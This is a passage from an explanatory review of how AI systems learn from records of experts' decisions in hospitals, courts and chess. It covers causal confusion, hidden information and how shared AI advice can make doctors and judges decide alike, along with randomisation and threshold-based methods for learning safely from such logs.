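The third model did not surpass its players. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that the difference between 1500 and 2000 is more than noise. Stronger players' moves in common positions also varied less, so voting could draw on less disagreement. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors this way gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

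A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested the idea on facts about invented people and places. In one experiment, each of 100 simulated experts knew a random fifth of the facts and was wrong about the rest in its own way. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled its answers at temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

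Abreu and colleagues also consider experts who share misconceptions, which a vote would preserve. A model that imitates these experts can still outperform them all if they write mostly about what they know. The same can happen in a hospital. Suppose one doctor makes the right decision in 90% of heart cases and 60% of lung cases, and another does the reverse. If a rota gives each doctor half of each kind of case, a model that imitates them at temperature 1 is right 75% of the time, like each doctor. If 80% of cases go to the doctor who is better at them, the model is right 84% of the time.

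Sending patients to the right specialist makes the log better to imitate, but it also removes the independence needed to compare doctors.

### Error or hidden information

In the ward, the bail study and the chess models, imitation helps when experts' departures from their usual decision are errors, and hurts when those departures reflect hidden information that the experts use well. Chess players have almost no hidden information, because the moves determine the position, so a vote mainly removes mistakes. New York's judges had hidden information, but on average it didn't improve their decisions. The ward's clinicians make no random errors, and they decide well because of their hidden information.

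Real experts usually have some of both. Suppose experts treat a share p of patients with the same record, p is more than half, and treatment helps on average. A model that treats all of these patients gains (1 − p) times the average treatment effect over a model that treats a random share p of them. It beats the experts only if this gain exceeds the covariance.

On the ward, consistency adds 0.5 × 12 = 6 points and the covariance is also 6 points, so a model that treated everyone would match the clinicians' combined recovery rate of 73%. But the clinicians treat exactly half of the patients, so the vote is tied. If the log had one fewer treated patient, the model would treat no one and the recovery rate would fall to 61%.

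If a log records decisions but not outcomes, we can't tell from it whether departures are errors or reflect information. This was possible in the bail study because it also had outcomes and comparable caseloads. On the ward, even outcomes and comparable caseloads wouldn't be enough to tell whether replacing the clinicians would do harm.

### Brake lights and yesterday's drug

A model can also predict decisions well from the wrong information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the second sees only the road. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the first model learns to brake when the light is on. When that model drives alone, no one else is braking to turn on the light,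 so the car fails to stop for a pedestrian. The second model drives well, even though it has less information.

They reproduced the problem in simulated tasks, including the video game Pong, by adding the expert's previous action to the model's input. In Pong, this made the model better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing.

Wang and co-authors tested driving models in a realistic video game. A model given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one without it, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other model. The collision counts varied widely, but the model given the path also needed more interventions.

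Hospital logs contain similar shortcuts, because doctors often continue whatever the patient is already taking. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* builds this tendency into its model of doctors' behaviour. This suits off-policy evaluation, which needs accurate probabilities of what doctors did. But a model that chose treatments on its own might keep giving a drug mainly because it gave the drug the day before, long after a doctor would have noticed a reason to stop.

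De Haan and colleagues' solution is to train a policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset the expert uses. They narrow down the 2ⁿ possible subsets of n inputs by letting the policy act and measuring how well it does, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different decisions. Both methods need information that isn't in the log. More of the same records may not help, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that they can make the confusion worse.

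The problem remains unsolved for machines that learn from human operators. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes driving models that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that tie their movements to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. Some researchers attribute such failures to feedback, in which a model's actions lead it into situations unlike its training data. Whatever the cause, engineers have so far needed a separate fix for each case, and the general remedy of repeatedly asking an expert is expensive. Accurately predicting experts' logged decisions is therefore weak evidence that a model can make those decisions safely.

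### Using earlier history as an instrument

Noise in the recorded actions can create shortcuts too. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an airline's staff set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that the log omits. Fluctuating operating costs then change the final price in ways the staff didn't know about when they set the margin. The recorded action is

aₜ = π(sₜ, uₜ) + εₜ,

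where sₜ is the recorded situation at time t, uₜ is what only the expert sees, π is the expert's policy, and εₜ is noise that nobody intended.

The noise is a problem when it lasts. Suppose a rise in fuel costs lasts two months. It raises the price in the first month, which reduces sales, and it raises the price again in the second. The log then shows low sales followed by high prices. An imitator would learn to raise prices when sales fall, although the staff never raised them for that reason.

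Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, applied instrumental variables to this problem. Shao and colleagues extend the approach to cases where the expert also has hidden information, and use earlier history as the instrument. Sales from before fuel costs rose can't reflect the rise, but they still help to predict current sales. If noise at one time is unrelated to noise k steps earlier, the policy they want to learn, π_h, satisfies

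E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

where hₜ is the history up to time t. Averaged over cases with the same older history, the noise cancels out. To find π_h, the researchers train one model to generate recent history and actions from the older history alone, and then fit the policy to what it generates.

The method assumes that the noise fades within a known time and that it adds to the action without changing how the expert responds to the situation. The second assumption is more plausible for a price or a dose than for a yes-or-no decision. The older history must also still predict the present, and this requirement is harder to meet as k grows. In simulated control tasks, the method outperformed earlier ones.

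The instrument here has a more limited purpose than the rota. It separates what experts intended from noise, but it doesn't show whether their intentions were good. It recovers hidden information only if that information left traces in the history. If the ward's log showed that A had treated a patient the day before, a model could infer that the patient was among the neediest 20 in every hundred, but it couldn't tell whether a new patient was.

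### Imitating the best clinician

Averaging good experts with bad ones seems wasteful when a log could show who gets the best results. Knecht, Zink and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Causal Behavioral Policy Learning*, propose a system that would do this for medicine:

1. Train a large model on the orders that all clinicians place, such as tests and treatments.
2. Adjust a separate copy of the model to each clinician's own cases.
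3. Estimate which clinician would achieve the best outcomes for each kind of patient.
4. For a new patient, use the copy that imitates that clinician.

This approach is attractive because the analyst has to estimate only the effect of being assigned to one clinician instead of another, not the effect of every test and drug in a long sequence. The model supplies the clinician's decisions.

Ranking clinicians correctly requires independence, which Knecht and colleagues consider plausible in many emergency departments. It also requires that one clinician be responsible for most decisions until the outcome, which they admit is often untrue, even within a single emergency visit.

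Each clinician also needs enough patients of each kind. Suppose 100 equally good doctors each treat 50 similar patients, 80% of whom recover on average. By chance alone, the doctor with the best results will usually have a recovery rate above 90%, and a system would gain nothing by imitating this doctor. Knecht and colleagues suggest considering only clinicians with enough data, or grouping similar ones, but grouping makes the "best clinician" less distinct.

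A correct ranking doesn't guarantee that a copy of the best clinician will get the same results. Knecht and colleagues also assume exclusion, which would fail if a clinician's success came partly from a good relationship with patients. Even independence and exclusion together don't guarantee that a copy will do as well. Both hold in the ward, where B and C are correctly ranked joint best at 75%, but a model of B treats a random half of patients and gets 67%, and a model of C treats a random 80% and gets 71%.

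The copy also needs the information the clinician uses to choose between patients. If B's skill lies in noticing that a patient looks grey, a model can learn it only if the hospital records that sign. For the copy to work in another hospital, the same orders would need to have the same effects there.

So far, Knecht and colleagues have carried out only the first step. They trained a model on 180,000 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. It predicted a patient's next orders from their previous orders alone, without test results or vital signs. It typically ranked the order that clinicians placed above about 89% of the roughly 900 possible ones. The experiment shows that orders are partly predictable, but it doesn't test the main idea, because the researchers did not build copies of individual clinicians, rank them or estimate any patient's outcome.

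### Language models and doctors who disagree

A more recent system from the same university learned treatment decisions from the records of 950 people with colon cancer. In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to ask for facts from a patient's record and then recommend a first treatment. They used reinforcement learning, but the training was close to imitation because another language model scored each attempt on the information gathered, the treatment and the reasoning, using the treating oncologist's documented decision as a reference.

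Training raised the model's average score on 142 new patients from 0.34 to 0.61. GPT-5.2, a much larger general model, scored 0.51. Four oncologists worked through 34 of the cases under the same rules and scored 0.57, while the trained model scored 0.60 on those patients.

The score in that comparison mainly measures agreement with one doctor's past decision, and no part of it depends on how the patient fared, so it does not show that the model treats cancer as well as oncologists do. The visiting oncologists averaged 2.9 out of 5 for their choice of treatment, against the model's 3.4. They may have made mistakes, or had good reasons to treat those patients differently. A model trained on one hospital's decisions has an advantage in guessing what that hospital's doctors did.

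Chen and colleagues recognise that their records may mix several styles of practice, so adding patients can also add differing policies for the model to fit. They compared the model's results across groups of patients with different oncologists and detected no differences. But each oncologist treated different patients, and without something like a rota to assign patients to oncologists, the researchers couldn't separate the effects of style from those of case mix.

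General language models don't seem to reproduce doctors' disagreements either. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, each with two defensible answers. They gave the dilemmas to 25 American physicians and posed each one ten times to 12 language models at temperature 1. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same answer.

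The models were far more consistent. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas. On average, the variability of a model's answers was almost uncorrelated with how much physicians disagreed (mean correlation −0.005, ranging from −0.18 to 0.29 across models).

The models' consistency alone isn't surprising. Each physician answered once, and a single physician asked ten times might be just as consistent as a model. Commercial models also receive further training after they learn to imitate text, which may make their answers less varied. The lack of correlation is more important, although a relationship is hard to detect when most models hardly vary. The dilemmas concern values, so the result may not apply to disagreements about which drug works.

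The study does not support using a model's repeated answers to estimate how doctors would split on a case. A developer looking for cases where experts disagree has to ask the experts or use a log that identifies who made each decision.

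## What happens when AI advice makes experts decide alike?

If doctors consult the same AI system and follow its advice, their decisions will become more alike, and their records will provide fewer comparisons between options. Developers may then train the next system on those records.

Suppose the hypothetical ward advises all three clinicians to use B's threshold, and they do. A's patients gain six recoveries per hundred, C's gain none, and the ward's recovery rate rises from 73% to 75%. But the clinicians now treat the same kinds of patients, so an analyst can't learn anything about the treatment by comparing them. With the old log, an analyst could tell that treating everyone instead of no one would change the recovery rate by between −20 and +20 percentage points. With the new log, the range is −59 to +41, the same as for B's patients alone.

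Even partial agreement weakens the estimate. If A and C move halfway towards B's threshold, their treatment rates differ by 30 percentage points instead of 60. The standard error of the estimated effect roughly doubles, so an analyst needs about four times as many patients for the same precision. The estimate also covers only 30 patients in each hundred, down from 60.

The disagreements that remain may be the least useful ones. A doctor who usually follows the system may depart from its advice because a patient looks unusual, and hidden reasons like this cause confounding.

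### How strongly recommendations move decisions

None of this happens if experts ignore the advice, but there is good evidence from Kentucky that they sometimes follow it. Bail judges there decided each case by phone after a court officer described it. The officer could also report whether a points system rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law kept these ratings but added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction.

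About 90% of defendants were low or moderate risk. Before the law, judges released 31% of these defendants without requiring money. Afterwards, that rate rose by 15 percentage points, or about 50%, relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation.

To estimate the effect on marginal cases, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. In an earlier version of the paper (Albright 2024), defendants just below the cut-off were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail after the law than those just above it. The gap was 6.1 points before the law, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". The other 7.6 points are an increase of almost 50% on a base of 16%. In the 2025 version, the estimated effect on marginal cases is 30–40%, after accounting for the law also requiring judges to consider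 the ratings, which they had apparently used in only about 80% of cases.

Albright suggests that recommendations change who gets the blame, as well as conveying information. If they only conveyed information, they should have had little effect on judges who already knew the rating. Suppose money bail keeps a defendant in jail half the time, which the judge counts as a harm of 10, and release leads to misconduct 20% of the time, which brings bad publicity that the judge counts as a harm of 40. The average harm to the judge is then 5 from money bail and 8 from release, so the judge requires money. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for misconduct, the average harm from release falls to 4 and the judge releases the defendant, although the predicted risk is the same. In line with this theory, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people with minor charges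 and no risk factors, whom judges hardly needed a rating to identify as low risk.

Recommendations have had less effect elsewhere. In Virginia, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median judge overruled the default attached to a sentencing risk tool about two-thirds of the time. Following the tool could have increased the share of eligible offenders that judges diverted from prison by up to a quarter, but the share went from 34% to 33%. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* found that judges vary widely in how often they follow pretrial advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal.

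The review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* cites studies in which doctors overrode roughly half to three-quarters of medication alerts. Advice built into routine work seems to have more influence. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a study of 20,506 patients in which prompts based on a model's predictions raised the rate of recorded conversations about serious illness from 3.4% to 13.5%.

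### Pressure to agree with the machine

Doctors may also follow AI advice to protect themselves in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on a study in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. Mock jurors considered invented lawsuits against radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI system had flagged the problem, jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had also missed the problem, or when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

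Real juries may behave differently, and courts have set few precedents. Both cases also involved a missed diagnosis, so they show pressure to act on an AI system's warnings but not to accept its reassurance. Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products cause harm. These laws would encourage independent judgment only if they also protected doctors who overrule the AI. Protecting only those who follow its advice would increase the pressure to agree.

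Many clinicians already consult the same system. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research on 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Between January 2024 and June 2026, the number using OpenEvidence each month rose from 355 to 703,265. They submitted 270 million queries, about half of them on clinical decisions, and often asked about fields outside their own specialty. The study did not examine how the answers affected patients. In the earlier test of medical dilemmas, most language models gave nearly the same answer every time, so a popular system could push many doctors in the same direction.

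### Has variation actually fallen?

Few studies have measured how much experts differ before and after receiving a shared tool. The most direct evidence comes from Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline, which introduced a risk score in 2016 partly to make its workers more consistent. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared the 11 workers who had handled at least 350 referrals both before and after the change. The workers' differences in how often they sent cases for investigation did not change significantly. Neither did their differences in how often those investigations led to further action or were soon followed by a new referral. Eleven workers are too few to rule out a moderate change, and the county changed its rules on home visits at the same time.

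*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed drugs for hypothetical patients with sepsis. AI advice shifted their fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with doctors who had no advice. Prescriptions became more alike when the recommended dose was below what doctors usually gave, but more spread out when it was above, as would happen if some doctors raised the dose and others ignored the advice. Showing doctors what their colleagues had prescribed affected the spread in the same way.

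Other studies measure whether a tool brings people's decisions closer to those of experts. In one study listed in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), trainees' median agreement with an expert panel rose from 0.7 to 0.8 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That suggests some convergence, but it doesn't show how much the trainees still differed from one another. Measurements from hospitals before and after they adopt an AI system are hard to find, so a general loss of variation is still only a plausible prediction.

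### The dispute over standardising

Differences between experts can harm people. *Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios* compared doctors within five American metropolitan areas in 14 situations that have guidelines for good care. It found sizeable differences between doctors even after adjusting for patients and neighbourhoods, although unrecorded differences between patients may explain some of them. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Health Care Teams* argues that standard processes can set a minimum level of quality, and that AI could reduce the constant oversight these processes need.

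AI advice can improve care. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a language model checked clinicians' work in 15 clinics during a study of nearly 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors than those without it, especially once the clinics encouraged its use. According to the paper, such tools must also adapt to legitimate differences in local norms.

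Fairness is another reason to standardise, because two people with the same needs should not get different decisions because of who was on duty. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) reports that racial differences in outcomes fell after the county introduced its score and related policies. But identical advice doesn't guarantee identical treatment. In Kentucky, judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient recommendation, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same risk score.

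The main argument against standardising early is that the standard may be wrong. In the example of the invented infection, the usual drug cures 80% of patients and a newer one cures 90%. If only one doctor in ten had started to prescribe the newer drug, a system that recommends the most common treatment would advise these doctors to stop. If they complied, ten fewer of every hundred patients they treat would recover, and new records would no longer contain the comparison that could reveal the mistake. Old records would still contain it, but they become less relevant as patients and treatments change.

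If the hospital had waited for researchers to compare the two drugs, the same system could have spread the better one. The case for standardising is therefore strong when good evidence already favours one option. It is much weaker for decisions such as sepsis dosing, where decades of research and international guidelines have not produced a clear answer. Even there, letting doctors differ is an inefficient way to learn. Doctors disagreed over tonsils for a century, and patients bore the consequences whether or not anyone used the records to find out who was right.

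A hospital that adopts a system can at least record each recommendation, the version that produced it and whether the doctor saw it. The hospital could also ask doctors for a provisional decision before they see the advice. This would show where they would have disagreed, but the log would still contain outcomes only for their final decisions.

### Creating variation on purpose

Hospitals and courts can replace accidental differences with deliberate ones, for example by randomising whether an expert sees the advice. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) uses an experiment of this kind on a judge's bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw a risk report in 948 of 1,891 cases, chosen at random, and remained free to decide every case. Researchers can therefore estimate the report's effect without making anyone's release depend directly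 on a lottery.

An organisation that plans to give everyone a tool can introduce it in stages. If a hospital randomly chooses which wards start first, the wards still waiting provide a comparison. That comparison ends when the last ward gets the tool, so the hospital has to decide in advance which outcomes to measure and how long the introduction must last.

Randomising the treatment itself gives more direct evidence, and a hospital can limit this to patients for whom the evidence is balanced. Suppose the ward records each patient's need, and its system recommends treatment for the 50 neediest patients in every hundred and no treatment for the 20 with the least need. For the 30 on whom B and C disagree, it chooses at random. After 3,000 patients, the ward would have 450 treated and 450 untreated patients from this middle group, enough to estimate the treatment's effect with a standard error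 of about 2.7 percentage points.

Each of the 30 patients could have received either option, depending on which doctor was on duty. That makes the trial easier to justify, but patients should still know that the choice is random and be able to refuse. They also lose the benefit of their own doctor's judgment if that doctor would have seen a good reason to prefer one option. Letting doctors override the random choice preserves that benefit, but directly comparing the two groups then measures the effect of the advice rather than of the option itself. Consent is harder to obtain in court, because a defendant facing jail can hardly refuse freely.

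### Using an algorithm's thresholds

An algorithm that never randomises still leaves some useful variation at its thresholds. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) extends the regression discontinuity method, which the earlier HIV study used with a single cut-off, to algorithms with many inputs. Because the algorithm uses only recorded information, an analyst who can run it knows every reason for its recommendation.

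Let A(x) be the probability that the algorithm recommends treatment for a case with features x. The approximate propensity score at x is the limit of the average of A over all points within some distance of x, as that distance shrinks to zero. A fixed rule has a score of 0 or 1 away from any threshold, and one-half on a straight boundary. If a rule requires two measurements to exceed their cut-offs, the score is one-quarter at the corner where a case just meets both.

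Narita and Yata prove that the data identify the effect of treatment at x only if this score lies strictly between 0 and 1. To estimate the effect, an analyst does the following:

1. For each case, generate many artificial cases with slightly different features and run the algorithm on them.
2. Calculate the share for which it recommends treatment, and keep only the real cases where this share is neither 0 nor 1.
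3. Compare cases with similar shares, using the algorithm's recommendation as an instrument for the treatment they received.

Narita and Yata applied this method to the Covid relief funding that American hospitals received under an eligibility formula. Eligible hospitals received about $14 million more on average. An ordinary regression suggested that each extra $1 million allowed a hospital to care for 5.58 more Covid patients. With the new method, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients, and Narita and Yata conclude that the money had little or no effect on how many Covid patients hospitals cared for.

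The result applies only to hospitals near the eligibility boundary. An algorithm can provide evidence about a wider group if it also randomises some decisions. Narita and Yata simulate such a system, which assigns recommendations at random to a small segment of the population and uses a fixed algorithm for the rest. Their method can combine the random decisions with those near the thresholds.

### Changing a fixed rule safely

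Sometimes an experiment is impossible and the only data come from a fixed rule. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a method that changes such a rule only where the change looks better even in the worst case. Like the earlier pesticide study, the method requires an assumption about how quickly outcomes can change from one kind of case to the next.

Suppose a hospital gives a drug to patients with a severity score of 10 or more. Of those with a score of 10, 70% recover. At every lower score, 60% recover without the drug. If the recovery rate with the drug can change by at most three percentage points for each point of severity, it must be at least 67% at a score of 9, 64% at 8 and 61% at 7. At 6 it could be as low as 58%. The safe rule therefore extends the drug to scores of 7, 8 and 9 but still withholds it at lower scores.

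If the assumption is true and the hospital has unlimited data, the new rule can't be worse than the old one. With limited data, the method uses confidence intervals, so some risk remains. Its caution can also mean smaller gains. In one of the paper's examples, an action helps everyone, but the safe rule extends it to only some of the people who weren't already receiving it, so outcomes improve by 2.5% instead of the 4.2% possible if everyone received it.

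Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the risk report in Dane County. The report flags defendants as at risk of committing a new violent crime if they score at least four points for age, current charges and past convictions. The flag always follows this rule, so no score has both flagged and unflagged defendants. The experiment showed how the whole report affected people at each score, and the researchers assumed a limit on how much this effect could change from one score to the next.

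If the court considers a new violent crime less than 11 times as harmful as an unnecessary flag, the safe rule flags only people with six points, which removes 95% of the flags. If it considers the crime at least 11 times as harmful, the threshold stays at four. The data did not show that higher thresholds prevent crime. The recommendation to flag fewer people came from the assumed harm of a flag, and from evidence that removing flags was unlikely to do more harm than it avoided.

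When the researchers instead counted the harm of the judge's decision to require cash bail, they found no change to the rule that met even a weak standard of statistical safety, because the report had too little effect on the judge's decisions and the estimates were too uncertain. Keeping the old rule for this reason doesn't mean it is a good one. The experiment varied only whether the judge saw the report. A trial that also randomised the flag among people near the threshold would have tested the rule more directly.
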